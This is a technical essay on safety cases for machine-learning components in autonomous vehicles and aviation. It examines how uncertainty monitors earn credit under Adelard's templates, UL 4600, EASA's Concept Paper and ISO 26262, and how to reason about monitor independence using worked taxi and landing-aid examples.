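Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. A "side claim" justifies a step in the reasoning, such as the step from several smaller claims to a larger one. "Defeaters" are reasons to doubt the case. Some suggest that a claim is false, as when a recording shows the monitor missing an error it should have caught. Others weaken the support for a claim, as when an assessor learns that all the test recordings come from one sunny month.

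The monitor template has a learned sensor, guards that monitor it, and recovery actions. An environment guard checks the operating conditions, a health guard checks the model's internal state, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within expected bounds. Before designing the guards, the developer has to establish that a safe and useful region of operation exists, and that the system can detect leaving it early enough to recover.

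This argument applies the template to the taxi, using invented figures from the earlier ISO 21448 example. The top claim is that the taxi fails to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb at most once per million hours and does not make too many needless emergency stops.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts an assessor would raise |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor:** without the monitor, the taxi would fail to slow once in 200,000 hours | Recordings from the planned routes in which independent reviewers marked every pedestrian | Do the recordings include enough dusk, rain and dark clothing? |
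| **Environment guard:** a light sensor ends driverless operation when it gets too dark | Bench tests of the sensor and its threshold | A dark coat may be hard to see even in permitted light |
| **Health guard:** disagreement within an ensemble flags at least 85% of misses within 0.3 seconds | Recorded misses replayed on the taxi's own computer | Networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same person |
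| **Behaviour guard:** the system raises an alarm when a tracked pedestrian vanishes | Recordings from which engineers have deleted some detections | This doesn't help if the network never found the person |
| **Recovery:** the taxi slows in time after 95% of correct alarms | Track tests with a dummy, on wet and dry roads | Are street conditions worse than those on the track? |
| **False alarms:** the taxi makes at most one needless emergency stop in 60,000 hours | Long test drives on the planned routes | Did engineers use the same alarm threshold as in the 85% test? |

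The side claim is that these parts together imply the top claim. The health guard and the recovery action together handle 0.85 × 0.95 = 81% of the failures, which leaves one unhandled failure about every 1.04 million hours. The developer takes no numerical credit for the other two guards, so anything they catch is extra margin. Without them, the margin is thin. If the health guard's true detection rate is 80% rather than 85%, the taxi fails to slow about once every 830,000 hours and the top claim is false.

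The multiplication also assumes that the 95% applies to the failures the guard flags. If most of those failures happen on wet roads at dusk and the track tests were mostly in dry daylight, the taxi may slow in time less often than that. The assessor would also need an argument that the ensemble is independent enough of the network it monitors.

The ensemble is itself a learned component, which raises a further problem. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their own example. They reason that guards need higher assurance than the sensor, and that a learned guard may be impossible to verify. But while a conventional guard that checks light levels is easy to build, one that catches undetected pedestrians is hard, so the developer may have no good alternative to a learned guard.

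Replacing the ensemble with another uncertainty method would not necessarily help. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that makes many altered copies of an input, concentrating on the features that most affect the output, and measures how often the model gives the same answer. If the answer rarely changes, the confidence is high. But if the model wrongly reports an empty kerb for every copy, the method will give high confidence to that wrong answer. They warn that, for a similar reason, the method is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

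They expect that testing confidence measures properly will probably take more diverse data than testing the model, and possibly more of it.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a developer can respond to an assessor's doubts with more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim or a different line of reasoning. Suppose a new test shows that the ensemble flags only half of the misses at dusk. More tests would confirm the problem, so the developer might narrow the claim to daylight. The argument then depends on the light sensor, and the developer has to explain what happens to a taxi that is still on the road when the light fades.

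### Does the lack of thresholds let a weak monitor pass?

The 85% in this argument came from the developer. UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety performance and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that whoever creates the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means. A developer with a poor monitor could therefore choose an undemanding definition, write a complete argument for it and still conform to the standard.

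The assessment process may not prevent this. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, says the assessor can work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor could therefore confirm that every claim about the monitor has evidence without judging whether 85% is enough. The assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not disclose the case itself. Conformance is also voluntary. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States has no mandatory federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles, though some states have their own requirements.

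The argument against a fixed threshold is that the right figure depends on the vehicle. Koopman (2023) argues in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* that "safe enough" is not a single number, since even a comparison with human drivers depends on which driver, when and where.

In the taxi example, the monitor needs a detection rate of about 84% to meet the target. If a second taxi's network caused one failure to slow every 20,000 hours instead of every 200,000, its monitor and fallback would have to handle 98% of the failures. Even a perfect monitor couldn't achieve that with a fallback that works 95% of the time. A slow delivery robot that fails once in two million hours would meet the same target without a monitor. A universal minimum detection rate of 90% would rule out the first taxi's adequate monitor and could allow one that leaves the second taxi far too dangerous. Developers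 might also reach the minimum by making the monitor more sensitive, which would cause more needless stops.

That is a good argument against a universal detection rate, but it doesn't explain why the developer should decide what rate is enough. UL 4600 does make a weak figure harder to hide. An SPI must have a threshold and belong to a claim, so a developer who uses one for the monitor has to write down the detection rate on which the case depends. If the developer wrote 60%, a technically competent assessor could work out that the taxi misses its target. This safeguard fails if no competent, sufficiently independent assessor examines the figure.

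Numerical limits for particular kinds of vehicle would avoid both problems. UL intends standards for end products to reference or require UL 4600, and those standards could add the limits. A standard for driverless taxis in towns, for example, could limit how often a taxi fails to slow for a pedestrian and require outside reviewers to check the count. Developers could then meet the limit with a better network, a better monitor or a lower speed.

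## What does EASA require of monitors, and what may they not compensate for?

A developer can satisfy UL 4600 without an uncertainty monitor if the safety case is sound without one. In aviation, EASA explicitly asks for runtime monitors. Its Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024), sets objectives for monitoring a learned component's inputs, outputs and confidence, and limits what a monitor can compensate for.

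The paper is guidance, so "require" is slightly too strong. Each objective describes what the applicant (the company seeking approval) "should" do. Many objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), EASA's current ideas about how to meet them. But EASA may refer to the paper in a certification project, and an applicant who ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with a person. At Level 2, the person must be able to intervene in every decision or action. The paper's use cases include a visual landing guidance system from a partnership between EASA and the company Daedalean. The use cases serve to check that applicants can achieve the objectives, and EASA applied the guidance only partially in them.

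The examples below use a simpler, invented landing aid. A camera films the runway, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a display shows this offset to the pilot. The aid fails silently when the offset is badly wrong but looks normal.

### The monitoring objectives

EASA calls the network, together with the ordinary hardware and software packaged with it, an "AI/ML constituent". Five EASA objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-08, describe how the system should monitor it.

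| Objective | What the system should do | Possible version in the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the confidence in each output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | An ensemble gives each offset an error range |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution | Limits on brightness and distance, plus a novelty detector for images |
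| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the specified performance limits | A comparison with satellite navigation |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether the confidence is within the specified limits | The display goes blank if the error range exceeds 10 metres |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | A log of every check on every approach |

EXP-05 mentions distribution as well as range because an input can be within every limit and still be unusual. For example, the training images may include wet runways and low sun but hardly any images with both. Checking each condition separately would pass an image that combines them.

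EXP-06 is difficult for a different reason. Nobody on board knows the true offset during an approach, so the system can't measure its own error. It can compare the network's offset with another source, or check that the offset doesn't jump by 40 metres between frames, but neither check would detect a steady error that the other source shares.

Together, EXP-04 and EXP-07 describe an uncertainty monitor more directly than anything in the published accounts of ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. Neither objective sets a minimum confidence or a limit on calibration error. EASA calls calibration important for surrogate models (fast approximations of slower simulations), but EXP-04 has no such wording. An overconfident network could therefore comply with both objectives, just as it could meet the confidence threshold in Abbaspour and colleagues' example.

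Other objectives partly close this gap. Under DA-02 the applicant writes requirements for monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and under DA-10 verifies the requirements placed on the constituent. The applicant still chooses the figures but has to show that the monitor meets them.

In its objectives on failure management, EASA also wants the system to diagnose a failure and tell the user, here the pilot, what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. An alarm based on ensemble disagreement indicates that the offset is doubtful, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a dirty lens, glare or an unfamiliar runway, so the applicant would need additional checks to find out.

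### Inputs outside the design limits

EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the conditions in which the whole system should work, and the ODD as those in which the constituent should work. The landing aid's OD might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. The constituent's ODD would set more detailed limits, such as the range of image brightness and camera angle.

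Inputs can leave these limits because of a sensor fault or a change in where the aircraft flies. For such cases, MOC-SA-01-3 lists three measures and expects applicants to need one or more of them:

- monitoring that detects inputs outside the ODD or the OD
- functions that let the constituent keep delivering the intended behaviour outside its ODD
- functions that keep the system safe outside its OD

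If sunlight dazzles the camera during an otherwise normal approach, the image is outside the ODD but the aircraft is still inside the OD. An alarm alone would leave the pilot without guidance in conditions where the system should provide it, so the applicant might design the system to switch to an offset calculated from satellite navigation. If the aircraft enters fog, it has left the OD. EASA accepts that the system can't perform its function there, but expects monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe, such as an instruction to break off the landing.

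EASA notes that checking the limits is fairly simple for inputs such as tables of sensor readings but much harder for images. It suggests an out-of-distribution detector from its earlier work with Daedalean as one technique for images.

### Where each kind of uncertainty belongs

Under MOC-SA-01-4, the applicant lists every source of uncertainty that affects the constituent and classifies each as aleatory or epistemic. MOC-SA-01-5 assigns the two kinds to different parts of the work.

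The applicant reduces aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and assesses how the remainder affects the whole system. For example, if camera noise makes the offset uncertain by two metres, this hardly matters on a runway 45 metres wide but might on a grass strip 15 metres wide. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the applicant has to account for this uncertainty in a way that "does not compromise safety". EASA points out that aviation already takes this cautious approach to imprecise failure rates for ordinary components.

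Applicants address epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in the data, the training and the resulting model. For example, if the training set has no snow-covered runways, the applicant collects pictures of them or excludes snow from the ODD.

This matters for the ensemble, since its disagreement is largely meant to reveal epistemic uncertainty. An applicant who knows that snow is missing from the data can't leave the gap and rely on the networks to disagree when snow appears. The ensemble may still be useful as a check for gaps that nobody noticed.

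The split is less clear in practice. An error on a wet runway at dusk may come from too few training images, from reflections that make the markings ambiguous, or from both. Learning assurance also never reduces epistemic uncertainty to zero, and MOC-SA-01-5 has no separate step for carrying the remainder into the system-level calculation. The paper addresses some of this remainder elsewhere, through the margin that applicants add for performance on new data and through "safety risk mitigation", both described below.

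### From test results to a failure probability

ISO 26262 has no failure rate for a trained network's errors, so FAME's monitor had no rate to reduce. Aviation practice has been similar. According to EASA, safety assessments assume that only hardware fails at random, and engineers rely on disciplined development to make software errors unlikely enough, rather than quantifying the software's reliability.

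EASA departs from this for learned components. When a quantitative assessment is necessary, it wants the performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how likely each failure mode is. It gives a nine-step example of how to produce that estimate. The last column applies the steps to the landing aid, using invented figures.

| Step | What the applicant does | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing before and after it | Ordinary software crops the image, and later smooths the offset across frames |
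| 2 | Establish the failure modes | Misleading guidance (wrong by over 10 metres, with no warning) and loss of guidance |
| 3 | Choose metrics and provisional thresholds | At most one approach in 10,000 with misleading guidance |
| 4 | Translate the metrics into a failure probability | 20 misleading results in 10,000 test approaches, or 0.2% |
| 5 | Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data, and set a margin | 0.1 percentage points |
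| 6 | Recalculate the probability with the margin | 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000 |
| 7 | Analyse how the post-processing changes the probability | Smoothing removes 90% of the failures, which leaves 3 in 10,000 |
| 8 | Study where errors are high and develop mitigations | Two-thirds of the failures occur in low sun |
| 9 | Derive the safety requirements | Limits on use in low sun, among others |

The margin in step 5 comes from the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its error on new data:

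out-of-sample error = in-sample error + generalisation gap

Nobody can observe the out-of-sample error in advance, so engineers calculate an upper bound on the gap between it and the in-sample error. They can base the bound on the model's complexity or on an evaluation with separate data, as in the landing aid's 10,000 test approaches.

The choice of bound can greatly change the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes no assumption about how common errors are, gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 independent approaches at 95% confidence. That would raise the landing aid's estimate from 0.2% to 1.4%. A bound that accounts for how rare errors were in the test gives the 0.1-point margin in the table. EASA expects some margins to be too large to use. The applicant can then constrain the learning process to get a stronger bound, or change the system's architecture.

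EASA expected its research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, to refine this part of the guidance. The project studied generalisation, data completeness and model robustness, and EASA has since published its final report. In a footnote to Issue 02, EASA says that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation. An applicant who follows the nine steps may therefore still not have resolved this problem.

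### Step 7 and numerical credit for a monitor

In step 7, EASA describes post-processing in general, without mentioning monitors. Post-processing usually improves performance or reduces the impact of the model's failures. An uncertainty monitor that blanks the display when the offset is doubtful also acts on the model's output and changes how often misleading guidance reaches the pilot, so it is reasonable to infer that a monitor could earn rate credit at this step.

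Two other passages support the inference. Under MOC-SA-01-6, the applicant should evaluate the means of detecting each failure mode. In its introduction to safety assessment, EASA also writes that uncertainty estimates may feed monitoring functions, which "contribute to the safety case". That sentence alone would support only evidence credit. The case for rate credit depends on reading it together with step 7, and EASA might not accept that reading in a real project.

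Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the misleading offsets that remain after smoothing, and the pilot responds safely to 95% of those alarms. Together they handle 76% of the failures, which reduces the rate of unhandled failures from 3 in 10,000 to about 0.7 in 10,000. This meets the goal of 1 in 10,000.

The applicant would have to be as cautious about the monitor as about the network. If the monitor's 80% detection rate is a test result and the rate on new data may be as low as 70%, 1.005 failures in 10,000 would remain and the landing aid would just miss its goal. The 80% must also apply to failures that remain after smoothing. Smoothing removes brief glitches, so the remaining errors tend to last for many frames, and a monitor that is good at detecting glitches may be poor at detecting these longer errors.

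A blank display is itself a failure mode, so the safety assessment needs a separate limit for loss of guidance. If the monitor also blanks the display on 2% of good approaches, it adds almost 200 losses of guidance per 10,000 approaches while preventing about two cases of misleading guidance. This may be worthwhile if the pilot can see the runway, but may not be if the pilot has come to depend on the display in haze.

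Step 8 may offer an easier solution. The bounds in step 5 hold on average over all inputs, so a dangerous condition can go unnoticed. In the landing aid, 20 of the 30 failures in step 6 occur in the 500 approaches with low sun ahead, a rate of 4%. The other 10 occur in the remaining 9,500 approaches, or about 0.1%. If the applicant excludes low sun from the ODD and smoothing still removes 90% of the failures, about 1.05 failures remain per 10,000 approaches, which almost meets the goal without any credit for the uncertainty monitor.

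A simple program can calculate the sun's position from the time, the aircraft's location and its heading. Engineers can assure it by conventional means, which is much easier than establishing an ensemble's detection rate. The airline cannot use the landing aid on 5% of its approaches.

### What safety risk mitigation may offset

EASA expects that engineers won't always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every learning assurance and explainability objective. In those cases, the applicant may add safety risk mitigation, an extra layer of protection against the remaining risk.

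Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the extra layer is necessary. EASA wants the decision to take account of how well the applicant has met the objectives, any in-service experience, the AI level and how critical the constituent is. A Level 2 system in a critical function will need the layer more often than a Level 1 system in a minor one.

Under SRM-02, the applicant puts the layer in place. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the output in real time, stops the system from acting on a bad output, and hands over to a traditional backup. For the landing aid, the backup could be a conventional radio landing system where the airport has one. Another option is to let the user switch the function off so that wrong outputs don't distract them.

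EASA allows the mitigation layer to compensate only for "partial coverage" of the explainability and learning assurance objectives. For example, a monitor with a backup could help when the applicant cannot calculate a generalisation bound tight enough to use, or cannot explain which parts of an image the network relies on.

A monitor can't compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, the information security work or the ethics-based assessment. The applicant must still analyse the effects of misleading guidance, even if a monitor will probably catch it, and must still analyse inputs outside the ODD.

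An applicant can still include a monitor in the design and rely on it in the safety assessment to show that the design is safe, but can't use it as a reason to leave out part of the analysis. This restriction makes sense because the analysis establishes which failures the monitor has to catch and how quickly. Without it, nobody could tell whether a detection rate of 80% was good enough.

EASA also wants the applicant to evaluate the mitigation functions in the safety assessment and, where necessary, to set and verify safety requirements for them, which may include independence from the constituent.

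EASA gives no figure for how much missing learning assurance a monitor can offset, and asks only that the mitigation be "commensurate with the residual risk/unknown". An applicant might therefore do little of the learning assurance, fit a monitor and claim "partial coverage". In practice the limit would depend on EASA's judgement in each project. An applicant with little learning assurance would also find it hard to complete the safety assessment, since steps 4 to 6 use learning assurance results.

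EASA places EXP-04 to EXP-08 in the explainability part of the paper, and safety risk mitigation may offset partial coverage of explainability. On a literal reading, an applicant who can't produce a useful confidence estimate could argue that a conventional safety net makes up for the missing estimate. This argument might be reasonable if the landing aid cross-checks every offset against an accurate independent source. EASA doesn't discuss this situation, so an applicant would need to raise it early.

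### Limits on assurance levels

Development Assurance Levels run from A, for hardware or software items whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, for those whose errors have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no level A or B items, because operational experience with the guidance is limited and some difficult objectives at the highest levels lack means of compliance.

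Ground-based air traffic systems use different scales, on which EASA excludes software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 3. The paper's comparison of the scales puts DAL C in the same column as SWAL 2 and AL 3. The limit is therefore stricter on the ground, because EASA accepts aircraft items at DAL C but excludes air traffic systems at SWAL 2 or AL 3.

EASA does not allow applicants to reduce the assurance level of any item inside an AI/ML constituent, even if the constituent also contains a monitor. For example, if a landing aid needs level C, the applicant can't use a good monitor inside the constituent to justify developing the network to level D.

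EASA's wording neither clearly forbids nor endorses giving a constituent a lower level because of safeguards outside it. EASA tells applicants to allocate levels from the whole system down to each constituent, using adapted versions of the existing aviation standards, and allows different constituents to have different levels. If a fully conventional system outside the landing aid could catch and correct any dangerous offset, the allocation might give the whole constituent a lower level from the start, with no reduction inside it. An uncertainty monitor would be a weak basis for such an argument, since it depends on the network it is supposed to guard against.

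EASA gives more credit to checks on software tools. In a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA wrote that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (formal evidence that engineers can trust the tool) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool's qualification level should match the risk.

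This comes close to assurance-level credit, but it depends on full verification, which is demanding. A maintenance engineer can recheck every crack that an AI tool marks on an X-ray, but must also look for cracks the tool missed. An uncertainty monitor that finds 80% of errors doesn't fully verify the output. The principle also concerns only tools on the ground, where people have time to check, and not equipment that guides an aircraft during landing.

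EASA describes the limits on assurance levels as temporary and plans to revisit them as experience grows. But experience with level C systems may reveal little about the rare failures that matter at level A, though it can still show whether applicants' estimates of failure probabilities are accurate.

### Continuous safety assessment

Two further objectives concern the system in service. The applicant identifies the data to record (SA-02) and defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold (SA-03). The indicators in UL 4600 have much the same structure.

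Some assumptions are easier to check than a detection rate. Suppose the landing aid's applicant kept low sun in the ODD and assumed that it would affect 5% of approaches. An airline then adds evening flights to airports with west-facing runways, and the share rises to 15%. If the network fails 4% of the time in low sun and 0.1% otherwise, its average failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.7%. The airline can detect this shift from flight times and runway directions, without knowing which offsets were wrong. If it set a threshold of 7% of approaches in low sun over three months, it would notice the shift before many failures occurred.

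Other problems are visible only in the recordings. A log of alarms alone would not suffice, because EASA wants the recordings to contain enough information to detect deviations from expected behaviour, including their time and severity, and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during each one.

Recording the images takes a lot of storage. An uncompressed high-definition colour image is about 6 megabytes, so recording ten a second during a five-minute approach takes almost 19 gigabytes. Compression would reduce this, but it could also remove the fine detail that caused an error. An applicant might instead keep every image from a random sample of approaches.

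For aircraft, EASA suggests using the process for candidate certification maintenance requirements. Aircraft makers already use it to set recurring checks for hidden failures that they identify in the safety assessment. For the landing aid, a mechanic could feed a set of stored misleading images into the system every few months and confirm that the monitor still raises the alarm. This test would show that the monitor still works as designed, but not that the stored images resemble new errors.

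EASA also anticipates that applicants will update the original safety assessment with data from service. If the nine-step calculation predicted seven misleading approaches in 100,000 and the recordings contain 30, the applicant has to find out which step was wrong. The error could be in the margin for new data, the effect of smoothing or the monitor's detection rate, for example.

If such a finding reveals a potentially unsafe condition, the aircraft maker must report and investigate it, and the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, which obliges operators to fix the problem. UL 4600 has no equivalent for a car developer who finds a violated indicator.

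### The proposed rules and the industry standard

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a November 2025 proposal that contains detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Like Issue 02, it covers Levels 1 and 2. It applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, and EASA plans to extend it later to other techniques such as reinforcement learning and generative AI.

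The main change is legal, since the proposal would create a regulatory framework, whereas Issue 02 is only guidance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal's summary mentions neither uncertainty monitors nor the limits on assurance levels, so it gives applicants no reason to expect more credit for a monitor.

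Over-reliance also matters when a pilot sees a confidence figure. Issue 02 treats it partly as an ethical question, but Waller showed it moving to human factors in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides inviting comments on the proposal. That seems a better place for it, since pilots may stop checking a landing aid that usually reports high confidence, and engineers can study this in a simulator.

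EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, and on 10 September Ryan described it as still to come. In the terms of reference, EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes that the work could affect, and plans to amend all related certification specifications.

EASA calls Proposed Issue 03 the last Concept Paper planned under its current AI roadmap. In September, after the consultation had ended, EASA still called it a proposed issue. The paper's largest addition for monitors is probably Level 3 (advanced automation), where the user may be somewhere else or absent.

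An alarm on the landing aid's display is useful only if a pilot is there to see it. On a drone that nobody is watching, the same alarm would have to trigger an automatic response, such as climbing away and trying to land again. The applicant could no longer rely on a person to notice errors the monitor missed. In Issue 02, EASA already expects safety risk mitigation to become more likely as the AI level rises, so monitors may become more common at Level 3 even if EASA gives them no extra credit.

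The industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 could eventually supply some of the missing detail, since EASA plans to use such standards to help complete its means of compliance. The committee missed its June 2026 target for the standard. EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month, and in October the working group's page gave a target of 31 December.

Even if the committee meets that date, applicants will have to wait for practical help using the standard. EUROCAE plans three companion reports for the end of June 2027: supporting information, use cases, and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

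## When is a monitor independent enough of the component it watches?

EASA may require a mitigation function to be independent of the learned component it protects. Two checks are statistically independent if a failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails on the same input. Independence lets engineers multiply the two failure rates to find how often both checks fail together. If a car's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and an independent second detector misses one in 100, both miss one in 100,000. If the second detector misses everyone the network misses, the pair still misses one in 1,000.

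Rate credit doesn't always depend on independence. If engineers measure the share of the network's own misses that the monitor flags, that figure already includes the effect of any weaknesses the two share. Engineers need independence when the network's miss rate and the monitor's detection rate come from separate tests. This may happen because a supplier measured the monitor on its own recordings, or because the network makes too few errors to measure the monitor on them.

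Building two systems separately does not make them independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite repeated experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Some inputs are hard for almost any design, so a failure of system A suggests a hard input, which makes a failure of system B more likely:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

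The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the earlier winter example, 30% of pedestrians appeared at dusk, and the network missed 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 1% at dusk. Suppose a second detector misses 5% by day and 50% at dusk, and the two fail independently within each condition. Their average miss rates are 0.37% and 18.5%, and multiplying these gives an estimate of 68 joint misses per 100,000 pedestrians. The true number is about 154, because both detectors miss a larger share of pedestrians at dusk.

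### What a monitor shares with the network

An uncertainty estimate can share the network's weights, training data and camera, and each shared part can make both fail on the same person. The table ranks four designs by how much they share with the network, from most to least.

| Monitor | Weights | Training data | Sensor | How it could fail together with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | Same | Same | Same | The network's early layers have lost the faint outline of the coat, so the score can't reflect it |
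| An ensemble | Different | Usually the same | Usually the same | Every member learned from too few dark coats |
| A separately trained out-of-distribution detector | Different, for a different task | Often the same | Usually the same | Glare hides the person from both |
| A conventional check on another sensor | None | None | Different | Heavy fog blinds both sensors, or both lose power |

The ranking depends on how engineers build each design. An ensemble whose members use different cameras and separately collected data could be more independent than an autoencoder that receives the same image as the network. A monitor can also be independent but useless. For example, a thermometer in the boot is independent of the camera network but cannot detect pedestrians.

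A monitor that detects a fault can still lose its independence if its alarm takes effect only when the component it watches also shows signs of failure. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flight over Europe in February 2005 in which two engines ran out of fuel while other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the pumping, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn the crew, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. They think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. A car developer might make the same mistake by letting a lidar alarm reach the brakes only when the camera network also reports low confidence.

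### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 requires independence before a developer can lower an ASIL through decomposition, which splits one safety requirement into two redundant ones. Engineering guides commonly list ASIL D split into two ASIL B requirements, or into one at ASIL D and one at QM. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each of the two requirements must achieve the safety goal on its own, and the developer must assign them to sufficiently independent elements. Otherwise, both keep the original ASIL.

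As with the redundant channels in ISO 21448, a lidar-based brake fits that rule better than an uncertainty estimate does, because there is no uncertainty to estimate without the network.

Developers show independence through a dependent failure analysis, which looks for two kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, one element causes another to fail, as when the network's software overwrites the monitor's memory. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both, such as a voltage drop on a shared power supply. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that independence means neither kind can violate a safety goal, whereas "freedom from interference" concerns only cascading failures. A protected area of memory for the monitor may therefore give freedom from interference, but it doesn't protect against a voltage drop on a shared supply.

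Neither analysis was meant for the case where two networks both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. ISO states that the part of ISO 26262 on decomposition does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. The networks in an ensemble could run on separate chips with separate power supplies and still share every gap in their training data. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) is an attempt to solve this problem. SAE's advance listing for the paper describes ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers, along the whole chain from sensors to driving decisions.

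Aviation has a similar trade. Littlewood and Rushby report that an older edition of ARP4754, SAE's guidance on developing aircraft systems, let a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor together make up a Level A system. Engineering guides to a later edition, ARP4754A, describe two kinds of independence behind such trades. Functional independence means that the two functions have different requirements, so one wrong requirement can't defeat both. Item development independence means that the designs differ enough that one development mistake doesn't affect both. The current edition is ARP4754B, from 2023, and an applicant would need to check its text before relying on the old trade or these definitions.

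Shared training data makes functional independence hard to claim. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, treat what a network learns from its data as the counterpart of low-level software requirements. If that is right, two networks trained on the same images have the same low-level requirements, even if different people wrote their code. Using a monitor to justify a lower assurance level for the component also requires the monitor to meet Level A, which nobody yet knows how to do with a learned component.

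In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants who use redundant items to check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. This tests independence more directly than a check for shared power supplies, but it is much harder to do. EASA also bans using a monitor to lower the assurance level of items inside the same constituent.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses an approach called run-time assurance. A complex function, which may be learned, controls the aircraft, and a simple, verified monitor switches control to a trusted backup if the aircraft is about to breach a safety limit. For example, a drone's monitor can compare the drone's position with a permitted area and switch to a conventional guidance system near the edge. Because this monitor uses position, its decision doesn't depend on how confident the learned function is or whether that confidence is justified.

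The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assesses run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk. It concludes that engineers need better methods for managing the uncertainties of learned models and recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

### Multiplying by a probability of perfection

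Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities without showing that two channels fail independently. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (situations in which it has to act). The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler.

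Call the complex channel A and let *a* be the probability that it fails on a random demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, which means that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of that, so let *b* be the probability that B is imperfect. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
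2. The right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. B either has a fault somewhere or it doesn't, whichever demand comes next. Knowing that it has one gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the first factor is simply *a*.
4. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ *a* × *b*.

The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Step 3 would not hold for an ordinary pair of channels. The second event would then be "B fails on this demand", which would suggest that the demand is hard and raise the probability that A fails above *a*.

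The result assumes that *a* and *b* are known, whereas real assessors only have beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*

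With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *a* = 10⁻³ and *b* = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from *C*. Reducing *b*, the probability that B is imperfect, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would only lower the bound to about 10⁻⁵, because *C* stays the same. As the channels improve, common causes therefore soon matter more than the quality of either channel.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, developed an alternative that does not assume anything about how the beliefs are linked. The assessor multiplies the bounds claimed for *a* and *b*, and adds the doubts about each claim. Someone who is 95% confident that *a* is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that *b* is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

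For a monitor that watches a continuously running system, Littlewood and Rushby use rates:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F* × *b*

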